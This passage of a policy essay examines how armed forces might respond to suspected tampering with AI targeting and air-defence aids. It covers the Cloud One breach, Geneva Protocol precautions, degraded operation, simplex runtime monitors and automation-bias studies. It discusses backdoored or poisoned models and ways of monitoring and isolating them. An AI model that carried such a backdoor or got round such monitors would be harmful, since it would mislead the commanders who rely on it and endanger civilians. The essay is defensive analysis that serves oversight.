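The task force also thought that protecting every system against the best attackers would cost too much. It proposed fully protecting a small part of the force, for example 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and keeping that part separate from the rest. For these systems, engineers should specify before any alarm when a system may connect to a network, when it must disconnect or run in a degraded mode, and how to recover it. Continuing to operate is then one of several planned options.

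The Defense Science Board also warned that commanders may quickly lose trust in their information during an attack, and that this trust is very hard to regain. Halting a system over a false alarm may teach commanders to distrust it even though it is sound. But if a system stays in normal use and later turns out to have been corrupted, the loss of trust would probably be worse, especially if its users learn that technicians had suspected the problem all along.

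NIST developed the same idea into engineering guidance for computer systems in general. NIST assumes that an adversary will breach the defences and stay for a long time, perhaps without anyone ever noticing. It defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions.

Anticipating an attack on the air-defence classifier would include storing an approved copy of the model and a set of recorded aircraft. The air force could withstand an attack if a second classifier, built by different people from different data, kept identifying aircraft correctly while an intruder was inside the first. To recover, staff would restore the clean model and settings. To adapt, they would change the design so that the same attack would not work again.

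Many of NIST's techniques don't depend on detecting an intrusion. One is non-persistence, in which staff or software regularly replace parts of a running system with fresh copies. This can remove an intruder nobody has noticed, though it won't help if the stored copy of the model contains a backdoor.

However, a system can withstand an attack without staying in normal use. NIST describes a resilient system as one that can keep carrying out essential functions in a degraded or debilitated state. Its guidance compares such systems to a human body, which fights off most infections but cannot defend itself against everything and may not fully recover. The need for resilience is a good reason to build spare capacity and independent checks in advance, but after an alarm it supports continuing to operate only if they already exist. A force with a single classifier and no way to check it cannot justify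 keeping it in normal use merely by saying that modern forces must operate through attacks.

### The Cloud One breach

On 27 November 2026, Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* disclosed an intrusion into a platform that hosts military AI. The Air Force began Cloud One in 2017 to bring its computing together on services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. In *Cloud One*, a 2023 FedScoop commentary, the platform's leaders counted about 100 applications. One lets aircrew report faulty equipment, and another holds military working dogs' records. Others are far more sensitive, including CBC2 and a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations.

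Two of the five anonymous sources said the discovery came "within the past month or so", during work to upgrade the platform. One source said the intruders had exploited a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the administrative layer of a cloud platform, and compared this layer to a universal remote control. Intruders with this access could in theory look up the condition of military aircraft or the movement of spare parts, but it was unclear whether these intruders had done so. Reuters could not establish who they were, how far they had got or whether they had stolen anything, and the Air Force declined to discuss the intrusion.

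Neither this report nor later coverage describes a shutdown. Applications apparently kept running, but the people in charge paused the transfer of more back-office applications to the Cloud One platform, blocked updates to those already there, and withdrew administrator rights from some users. Investigators called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to assess the damage.

The sources didn't explain these restrictions, but they make sense if an intruder may still control the administrative layer. The intruder could insert altered software into a routine update, and a hostile change is easier to spot when nobody is making legitimate ones. Having fewer administrator accounts also gives an intruder fewer to exploit.

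The freeze stopped Air Force staff from installing fixes for their applications just after technology companies had disclosed a new batch of serious software vulnerabilities. It may have hindered one intruder, but it left known vulnerabilities open to others, and more would accumulate with every week of the investigation. The risk would be lower if a small team could inspect urgent fixes and install them one at a time. The freeze probably also ended the investigation's secrecy, because anyone watching from the control plane would be likely to notice that updates had stopped.

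Published accounts conflict on when the breach happened and how serious it was. The Associated Press (2026) relied on one anonymous person, who dated the infiltration to early 2026 and described it as a minor nuisance that affected no mission-critical or classified systems. One of the sources in the earlier report had called the breach "a big deal". The AP's source also said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had already mitigated the threat, although the White House's National Security Council and Homeland Security Council were still involved in an investigation.

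The dates may be compatible, because one account gives the date of the entry and the other gives the date of its discovery. If both are right, the intruders were inside for more than half a year before anyone noticed, which would fit NIST's warning that detection can take months or years.

The disagreement about severity is harder to resolve. The sources may disagree partly because they were judging different things. Access to a control plane is serious because of what it makes possible, but someone who counts only the damage could call the same event minor. Reuters had more sources, and they described specific disruption that the Associated Press account doesn't contradict. Only one unnamed person said that no critical system suffered, and the investigation is still open. It's reasonable to accept that the disruption was real and to treat the extent of the intrusion as unknown.

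Neither account says that the intruders reached CBC2. BayToday, a Canadian news site, describes CBC2 as classified technology, so if the assurance about classified systems is correct, the intruders did not reach it. This matters here because CBC2 uses AI to support decisions. The Western Air Defense Sector's *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system* says that CBC2 includes artificial intelligence and machine learning to help staff follow events, and that it develops courses of action for leaders to choose from. The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month* quotes an official release that calls these courses of action "machine-generated". The public descriptions don't reveal how much of CBC2's picture of events depends on models that learned from data.

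The breach shows a possible way into military AI, though it is not a confirmed intrusion into such a system. An intruder who controls the platform underneath an application may be able to alter it without setting off the application's own alarms. The people responsible for CBC2 would have had reason to think a compromise more likely as soon as they heard about the platform breach, even if every check inside CBC2 was clean. Sharing a platform can improve security, and the Defense Science Board reported in 2013 that a well-designed cloud would cope much better with known vulnerabilities. But one breach of a shared platform also casts doubt on many applications. Cloud One's leaders had claimed in 2023 that they had repelled every attempt to get in.

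### Precautions and verification in attack

A state that keeps using a suspect logistics application may lose track of spare parts, but one that keeps using a suspect targeting aid may kill people whom the law of armed conflict protects. The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified this treaty, though the Pentagon's law of war manual contains similar duties.

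Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it interpreted "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

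Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action, attackers must presume that it is not. These presumptions don't settle some doubts, such as whether a shape in a video is a bus or a missile launcher, and attackers then have to rely mainly on the duty to verify.

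The legally relevant doubt is doubt about the target, which an intrusion alarm creates only indirectly. Suppose that a vision model's launcher labels are normally right 95% of the time, and that a tampered version's would be right only 50% of the time. In the air-defence example, the probability of a compromise was 15% after the first alarm, so the labels would be right about 88% of the time. After a positive second check, that probability rose to 59%, and the labels would be right about 68% of the time. An analyst who examines the original video could remove most of the doubt about one launcher, even if the model remained under suspicion.

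Continuing to use an AI aid during an investigation is easiest to defend when the aid only suggests where to look and people confirm each target using a source the intruder could not have altered. An analyst who checks the aid's labels against a video feed could confirm a false target if the intruder also controlled the feed.

Attackers likely breach Article 57 if they know about the alarm, have time and an independent way to check the target, and still strike relying only on the model's label, because they have skipped a feasible check. A headquarters set up to approve a thousand targets an hour can't easily claim it lacked time, since it could usually approve fewer. Once tests have shown that the model marks civilian vehicles as military, nobody can reasonably treat its label as verification.

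An urgent target with no second source is much harder to judge. If a launcher seems about to fire, there is little time and fewer checks are feasible. Article 50's presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt still applies, but states disagree about how much doubt triggers it. Britain has said that it applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The treaty gives no percentage, but on Britain's view a 12% chance that the label is wrong might not be enough, while a 32% chance would be hard to dismiss.

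The person who approves the strike may not know about the alarm. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said its intelligence officers had been trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and got the location wrong, an explanation China rejected. Later checks missed the mistake because the databases still showed the embassy at its old address. The false data came from a fault, but it would have misled the aircrew in the same way if it had come from tampering.

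A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reported in 2000 that commanders must have an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and that the duty to do everything feasible to verify them is high but not absolute. It advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible for the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because others had given them the wrong information. By similar reasoning, an officer who never hears about an intrusion alarm may be blameless, but the people who withheld it might not be. This limits how secretly a state can watch an intruder. If it hides the alarm from its targeting staff to keep the intruder unaware, it deprives them of information they need to verify targets.

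Supporters of continuing can reply that withdrawing the system may also endanger civilians. Maven's map outlines no-strike zones, and its combined feeds might reveal people near a launcher whom a tired analyst watching a single video feed would miss. If using such a tool is a feasible precaution, a force that stops using it over weak signs of an intrusion could fail to comply with Article 57.

This reply depends on how well people do without the aid. If unaided staff identify launchers correctly 80% of the time, the suspect model in the example remains more accurate until the probability of a compromise reaches one third. But the example assumes that a compromise reduces the model's accuracy to 50%, and an enemy may reduce it much further. If the intruder steered the labels towards civilian lorries, so that only 10% were right, the model would lose its advantage at a probability of about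 18%, just above the 15% that followed the first alarm. In the old figures for Maven, human analysts were more accurate than the software even without a compromise. A force that wants to rely on this reply needs current measurements of both human and software accuracy.

The reply also assumes that the attack has to go ahead. A commander who cannot verify that a warehouse holds weapons can often wait a day, and then nobody dies because of an error by the tampered model or a tired analyst. The argument is much stronger in defence, when hostile aircraft seem to be closing on a city and civilians could also die if the force holds fire. Outside such emergencies, a commander might operate in a degraded mode, keeping the no-strike outlines and dropping the target suggestions. A false outline would usually just spare a lawful target, but a deleted one could lead to an attack on a hospital. Staff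 would therefore still have to compare the map with a no-strike list stored where the intruder could not reach it.

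## Operating with reduced reliance on the AI

A headquarters that keeps Maven's no-strike outlines but drops its target suggestions is using the system in a degraded mode. This mode suits the many cases in which an alarm is too serious to ignore but nobody has shown that the outputs are wrong. The Air Force's restrictions on Cloud One were a similar compromise.

Staff can reduce their reliance on the AI by isolating the suspect component, switching to an older model or simpler software, requiring independent confirmation of the system's outputs, or removing its authority to trigger action. They should often combine these measures, because each one stops different kinds of tampering.

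### Four forms of degraded operation

Isolation means cutting a component off from the rest of the system. If the alarm concerns the language model that summarises intelligence reports, staff can disconnect that model and leave the map, the feeds and the vision model running. Tampering inside the language model then stops affecting new decisions. However, isolation does not correct any false summaries that officers have already copied into their plans. Isolating one component also fails if the intruder has corrupted a feed that several components share.

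Staff can isolate a component only if engineers have built the system so that its parts work separately. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design for robots and vehicles. The neural network and the safety functions run in separate virtual machines on the same computer. A hypervisor, a small program that divides the hardware between them, can shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup. Malicious software inside a virtual machine cannot reach the hypervisor, which runs outside it, but an intruder who did get into the hypervisor would control both virtual machines.

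Switching to an older model or a simpler program removes whatever an intruder added after staff saved that version. Last month's approved copy solves the problem if someone replaced the vision model last night, but it probably contains the same backdoor as the current model if poisoned images entered the training data two years ago.

Even a clean old model may perform badly. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that models tend to fail in conditions that differ from their training. For example, some models predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains successfully until people changed their habits in the 2020 pandemic. Similarly, an aircraft classifier trained before the enemy introduced a new drone may not recognise it.

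Under independent confirmation, operators still see the AI's labels but may not act on one until a second source supports it. Missile-warning crews use the same principle when they compare independent sensors. In the earlier example, a vision model's launcher labels would be right about 68% of the time after two positive checks for an intrusion. Suppose that a separate source rejects 90% of the false labels and 5% of the true ones. Out of 100 labels, about 65 true ones and 3 false ones would remain, so the remaining labels would be right about 95% of the time, as often as a clean model's.

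Confirming the software's labels only works for targets that it reports. If an intruder has made the model omit a launcher, there is no label to confirm. Analysts therefore also have to search some of the areas that the software shows as empty, which leaves them less time to confirm targets elsewhere.

Removing an AI system's authority to act matters if the system does more than advise, but changes almost nothing if it only gives advice. Some systems can turn a sensor towards a suspected aircraft, alert another unit or add a target to their queue without human approval. If a person has to approve each of these steps, tampering can't take effect before someone has a chance to notice it. But any false labels it produces will still appear on the screen, and a person who believes them will approve the wrong action.

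The table applies the four forms to different kinds of tampering with a targeting aid.

| Tampering | Isolate the component | Use an older model | Confirm independently | Remove authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the vision model last night | Stops it | Stops it | Catches false targets but not hidden ones | Stops automatic effects only |
| The original training data contained a backdoor | Stops it if staff suspect the right component | Usually leaves it | Catches false targets but not hidden ones | Stops automatic effects only |
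| An enemy sends a false video feed | Works only if staff cut the feed | Leaves it | Catches false targets if the second source is separate | Stops automatic effects only |
| An intruder controls the administrative layer | The intruder may reconnect the component | The intruder may alter the older copy too | Works if the second source is outside the platform | The intruder may restore the authority |

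Isolation is usually the only one of these measures that can stop an intruder who only wants to read files, and it works only if it cuts the route the intruder is using.

### How the simplex design works

Engineers have a well-developed method, called the simplex architecture, for using a complex component they don't trust. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered it for control systems. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list.

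Suppose that engineers have a fast sorting program too complicated to verify, and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing any item. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if an enemy has rewritten the fast program, as long as the enemy cannot tamper with the check or the slow program.

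A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no single correct one. The simplex design checks where the command would lead:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out what state the vehicle would be in after that command, including its position and speed.
3. If a simple, verified controller could still recover from that state, the monitor allows the command.
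4. If it could not, the monitor gives control to the simple controller, and returns it once the vehicle is safe again.

To state the guarantee mathematically, let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the vehicle safe, let x be the present state, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows command u. The monitor allows the complex controller's command u only if f(x, u) is in R. If the vehicle starts in R and the simple controller never takes it out of R, then it stays in R whatever the complex controller proposes.

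*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor can tolerate clumsy driving as long as there is time to take over. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is much more sophisticated than its backup. The backup uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years, and the normal software should keep the aircraft within the limits that the backup can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an even simpler fallback, the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that Auto GCAS uses to prevent aircraft from flying into the ground.

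This approach avoids much of the uncertainty about alarms because the monitor only has to detect that a command is dangerous. It doesn't have to determine whether a fault or an intruder caused the command, or how probable an intrusion was beforehand.

However, Sha attaches three conditions to the guarantee. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, the simple controller must act in time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes an ordinary failure in which a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the simple controller. An intruder makes the first condition harder to meet because they may attack the monitor on purpose.

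The fallback does not have to be simple. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The design therefore depends on the check, which remains difficult to get right even for vehicles. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), success still depends on a switching rule that is safe but not so cautious that it underuses the better controller.

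### Why classification is harder

Checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it, but there is no similar shortcut for checking the label "hostile aircraft". A monitor would have to recognise the aircraft, which is the task the classifier may have got wrong. A second neural network could do this, but Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, warn that duplicated computing remains vulnerable to faults the copies share, which are common in learned components. A model's confidence estimate can reveal some doubtful labels, but it offers no guarantee, and an intruder who altered the model might also have altered the estimate.

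In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the simplex design to perception by avoiding classification. They wanted to stop driverless cars from hitting obstacles that the cars' neural networks had missed, so they added a laser scanner and a geometric program that only determines whether something is in the way. They proved that the program detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ ax + b, where a and b depend on the equipment. They could then calculate a maximum safe speed from the detection distance and the strength of the brakes.

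This works because a car must avoid a pedestrian and a parked lorry alike. Confusion about the type of obstacle can even be dangerous. The researchers cite a fatal crash in which a car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so ignored her. But in targeting, the type of object matters most. A geometric check on Maven could confirm that something stands where the software has drawn a box. That would expose a launcher falsely reported in an empty field, but not a school bus relabelled as a launcher.

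A car also has a safe option, which is to stop. According to the 2026 paper, a full stop is the only action the earlier design could order. In a planned attack, holding fire serves much the same purpose, but in air defence it may let a bomber through.

The simplex approach is therefore most useful for limiting what a targeting aid can recommend. A small separate program could reject any strike inside a protected zone, using a no-strike list that the intruder cannot reach. It could also reject an aircraft track that implies an impossible speed. Such rules would stop some dangerous recommendations, whatever their cause. But a label can pass every rule and still be wrong, so a person has to check the labels that pass.

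### The West Point experiment

Reduced reliance depends on people being able to tell when to disregard the software. They may err through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it in favour of their own judgment even when the advice is better.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. This group came from a 2022 survey in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, so it doesn't represent only the American public.

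Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst and whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still in progress. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

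Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%).

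The figures for algorithm aversion were much higher, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but they probably exaggerate how often people reject good advice. The researchers counted a rejection when the advice was correct and the participant did not switch answers. This count seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, because the comparison covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer.

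Rejecting a system's correct output can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

The result about the adviser's testing is the most relevant to degraded operation. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they believed the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when they believed testing was incomplete. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. So a warning can make trained people rely on advice less. But these figures combine rounds with right and wrong advice, so they don't show that the warning helped cadets tell the two apart.

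It is also uncertain whether training explains the difference between the groups. Cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The estimates adjust for practice scores but can't adjust for every difference between a cadet and a student of the same age.

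The experiment probably understates the danger from a compromised targeting aid. Participants had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the image with the box already drawn on it. The experiment also had no rounds in which an aid failed to flag an enemy that participants should have noticed, so it cannot show how people would cope with targets hidden by the aid.

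### Suspicion and repeated false alarms

An earlier study, *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), tested how 32 Air Force officers responded to simulated cyber attacks while supervising an unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios. A detector could alert them to an attack. When it gave a false alert, 95.3% of their responses were highly desirable. The officers did worse when it missed an attack, becoming more suspicious and taking longer to respond. They relied too much on the system in 21.9% of these cases, and 17.2% of their responses were less desirable. The numbers are small, since these percentages would fit 64 responses to each kind of event, two per officer.

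More suspicious officers also made worse and slower decisions overall. This may be partly because the harder scenarios made them suspicious. Even so, a commander shouldn't assume that telling staff to be suspicious of everything is harmless.

The officers had little time to grow tired of false alerts. Over a longer period, people may respond to alarms more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting as if there is a threat when an aid gives a warning, from reliance, which means acting as if there is none when the aid is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they don't make the aid's silence less informative. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports experiments in which false alarms reduced both, while missed threats reduced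 only reliance. An air-defence operator who has sat through many false threat warnings may thus be slow to accept a real one, and may also waste time checking for threats when the aid is correctly silent.

An aid that gives many false alarms can be worse than no aid. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a Canadian university to find mines in sonar images, with and without software that drew a box around suspected mines. The researchers kept the software's accuracy at 83% but changed the kind of mistake it made, so that it gave false alarms in either 12% or 24% of the images without a mine. Late in the session, participants were worse at distinguishing mines from other objects with the higher false alarm rate than they were without the software.

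Half of the participants knew the software's false-alarm rate. They trusted the software more and applied a similar standard for reporting a mine in both settings, while uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the software gave more false alarms. Knowing the rate did not make participants better at finding mines, but it made their behaviour more predictable, which helps a commander judge their reports.

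Studies outside the armed forces also find that people tire of false alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review for nurses, covers 48 studies of patient alerts and classes 30 of them as mostly negative. Some staff ignored the alarms, and others deliberately disabled them. But there is no known false-alarm rate at which trust collapses. In a driving experiment described in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. Some other driving studies found similar compliance at quite different false-alarm rates.

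### Skill and staff for manual work

Even if a state correctly discounts the software's output, it must still decide who will do the software's work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to AI recommendations may erode people's ability to make complex assessments themselves. This is plausible, but their memo contains no measurements from which to estimate how quickly a targeting cell would lose the skill.

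People also become less attentive while an aid is working, even if they have not lost any skill over the long term. Research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people who monitor an aid detect errors less well than people who do the task by hand, even when the aid is unreliable. This affects both experts and novices. An analyst who only confirms labels may therefore be a weaker check than the same analyst examining an unmarked image.

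Practice can improve unaided work quickly, at least in a simple visual task. In the mine-hunting experiment, average unaided accuracy rose from 70% to 84% within one session. The participants were novices, so the result may not show how quickly experts would recover a skill they had lost. Identifying a target from radar, intercepted calls and informants' reports is also much harder than spotting a shape in a sonar image.

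Lack of staff may be a greater obstacle than lack of skill. If the Maven cell of about 20 people had to return to the methods that once took more than 2,000 staff, it could do about 1% of the work. A force that has cut its targeting staff because of AI cannot regain the old capacity by ordering everyone to work manually. It has to decide in advance which tasks to drop, and the obvious candidates are attacks that can wait.

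### A label that people ignore or take too seriously

Critics of degraded operation can object that busy staff may ignore a "possibly compromised" label, especially if earlier alarms proved false, or reject everything on the screen, including the parts that still work. Distrust may also spread from one aid to others, a problem that *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) studied in a simulated aviation task.

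The evidence supports the first worry more than the second. In the West Point comparison, the public barely reacted when told that an adviser was still in testing. Cadets did react, but they did not reject all advice. However, "still undergoing testing" is a much milder warning than "an enemy may have altered this", and no experiment described here tested the stronger wording.

A vague notice leaves each analyst to decide how much to discount the AI's outputs, so two analysts may treat the same launcher differently. A better notice would specify which outputs are in doubt, whether the concern is false targets or hidden ones, and what staff must do before acting. For example, staff might have to confirm every vehicle label in the northern sector with a patrol or a separate aircraft and search two supposedly empty roads each hour, but keep using the supply map as normal. The notice should also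 give a time for review, so that it doesn't stay up so long that people stop reading it.

Procedures can make the notice harder to ignore. The software could block a target from being passed on until an analyst enters the second source, if the intruder cannot change this rule. Analysts could also record what they see in the unmarked image before the label appears, as the cadets did. This is slower because it hides the boxes that make Maven fast, so it suits strikes on people and buildings better than routine tracking. A detailed notice would show an intruder who can read it what the defenders have found, so staff may have to circulate it by telephone or on a separate network.

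Training can give staff practice in using a system they only partly trust. Instructors could insert known errors into recorded missions, including deleted targets as well as false ones, and mark the system as suspect in only some of the missions. They should then measure how often staff accept wrong labels, reject right ones and miss targets the software has hidden. A single accuracy score would not show whether a team avoided bad advice only by rejecting all advice.

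Exercises in which the software never fails may teach staff to stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But in the experiment on intrusion alarms described earlier, people who had trained on mostly false alarms later missed more real threats. Instructors should therefore include enough real tampering that staff learn to investigate alarms, and should tell them afterwards which alarms were real.

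### A fallback that is corrupt or too slow

The other objection is that the fallback may fail along with the main system. An older model may contain the same backdoor, and regular retraining makes this more likely. If Maven's developers still work in 90-day cycles, an intruder who has been inside for six months has had about two cycles to poison a new version, so last month's copy may be no safer than today's.

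A fallback that uses different data can avoid this. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) proposes backup models that each leave out some of the main model's inputs. If one group of inputs fails, staff switch to a backup that doesn't use it. An air force could keep one aircraft classifier that uses only radar and another that uses only cameras. If an intruder corrupted the video feed, the radar classifier would be unaffected, though it would probably be less accurate than a model that used both.

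This requires staff to know which input is corrupt. It also protects only against bad live data, not poisoned training data, unless developers trained the backup on separately collected examples. A hand-written rule based on an aircraft's speed and height has no training data to poison, but it still depends on the radar feed and will give cruder results. A force should therefore keep a record of what each fallback shares with the main system, including its training data, live feeds, supplier, network and administrators. A fallback that shares all five offers hardly any protection against an intruder, even if it uses a very different algorithm.

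Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose addressing part of this when deciding whether to put military AI into service. Their readiness assessment would cover control over model versions, a fallback or "kill switch", and user training. They present it as a framework and report no results from units that have tried it. Militaries using it would at least check for a fallback while they can still delay deployment, rather than during an attack.

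A clean fallback helps only if it is ready before the decision is made. In the simplex design, the simple controller and the monitor run in every control cycle, so the simple controller can take over immediately. A stored model takes longer because technicians have to find, approve and install it. For air defence, the fallback should probably run continuously alongside the main classifier, which uses more computing power but also lets staff compare the two systems' labels. For planning supplies, a copy that takes half a day to restore may be good enough.

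Exercises are the only realistic way to find out which kind of fallback a force has. Organisers can withdraw a feed or a model without notice and time how long staff take to produce usable results again, including the time spent finding someone with the authority to switch. The exercise should then continue for at least a full shift, because people may manage for an hour through effort they cannot sustain. An air-defence cell that has three minutes to identify an aircraft but needs twenty to switch over has no fallback for that task, even if its plans include one.

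Regular shifts without the AI would also reveal how much skill staff have lost. Units can run these shifts on recorded missions with known answers, so that no real operation depends on staff who are out of practice. Commanders need a current comparison of human and software accuracy to decide which tasks people can take over, and the results would provide it. They would also show how many people each task requires. A unit that never has enough people on duty should plan to do less when its software is under suspicion.

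## Halting the system and returning it to service

A halt lasts until the people responsible judge the system trustworthy, so an order to halt has to name someone who can end it and set a standard for doing so. Otherwise the halt may drag on because nobody wants to risk ending it, or it may end too soon because staff are busy and want the system back.

Halting a system can mean stopping the software, cutting its connections, or stopping the activity it supports, and these have different effects. Switching off Maven's vision model stops new boxes from appearing on the map, but it doesn't withdraw the targets the model proposed yesterday, which may already be in an aircrew's orders. Shutting down the computer may also destroy evidence, because some malicious software exists only in working memory, which is erased when the power goes off.

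Cutting the system's connections leaves the software running but stops data from entering or leaving. The intruder loses remote control, and technicians can study the intrusion. Anyone still watching a local screen can be misled, though, so users have to stop using the system too.

Stopping the activity means, for example, suspending strikes in one sector while the software stays on. This is the only kind of halt that covers targets the software produced before the halt. It is also usually the most disruptive, because it stops everything the force was doing there, including work that never depended on the software.

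A civilian case from December 2020 shows how a government may combine these steps. Intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network-management program. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. Agencies with the necessary skills had to copy the machines' memory first. The agencies kept working, but many lost a tool they used to monitor their networks.

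### The case for halting

The best argument for halting is that people cannot correct for errors they cannot see. Operators may not notice when an altered targeting aid gives them wrong information, but if it is switched off, they will know and will look for information elsewhere.

Some errors are also irreversible. A postponed strike can usually go ahead the next day if the targeting aid turns out to be sound, but deaths caused by a false label cannot be undone. This difference can justify a halt even when the system probably has not been tampered with.

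Stopping a system also prevents it from producing new misleading outputs, even if its users handle warnings badly. In the West Point experiment, members of the public relied on an AI adviser almost as much when they believed its testing was incomplete. If a targeting cell behaves the same way, removing the system's labels from the screen will protect the cell better than marking them "possibly compromised".

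However, halting the system removes correct outputs along with false ones, shows the intruder that the defenders have noticed something, and gives an enemy a reason to stage alarms. The argument from irreversible errors also rests on the assumption that the dangerous mistake is to act, so it is much weaker when the danger lies in doing nothing.

### Whether "off" is safe

Switching off a targeting aid used in planned attacks is fairly safe if the commander is willing to wait, but not if the headquarters keeps the same strike schedule and has tired staff do the software's work. A commander who halts the aid should therefore also decide how many strikes to postpone.

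Operators of an air-defence warning system cannot wait in the same way, because the enemy chooses when to attack. Suppose a clean system detects 95% of hostile aircraft, a compromised one detects none, and the older backup equipment detects 60%. In the earlier example, the probability of compromise was 15% after the first alarm. At that probability, the suspect system would detect about 81% of hostile aircraft on average, and switching it off would reduce detection to 60%. After a positive second check, the probability of compromise rose to 59%. The suspect system would then detect only about 39%, so the older equipment would be the better choice if the force could use only one of them.

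A force that can run both systems does better than it would with either alone. If the two systems miss aircraft independently and operators investigate a warning from either, they will detect about 92% of aircraft at the lower probability of compromise and 76% at the higher one. This works only if operators don't take silence from the suspect system as evidence that the sky is clear. They must also be able to cope with false threat warnings, which an intruder could produce in large numbers. If false warnings start to cause attacks on airliners, the case for switching the system off becomes strong again.

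Keeping a defensive system running can also be deadly. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi missile approached. A small rounding error in the battery's timekeeping had grown with every hour, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

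The GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 1992 that the Army had received data about the Patriot system's timing problem two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran. Restarting the system would have reset the clock, but the Army warned crews only about "very long" running times and did not specify how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. This was a fault in conventional software, not an intrusion into AI, but it suggests a useful kind of halt for warning systems. Batteries can take turns stopping briefly for a restart or a check while others cover the area.

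### What official rules require

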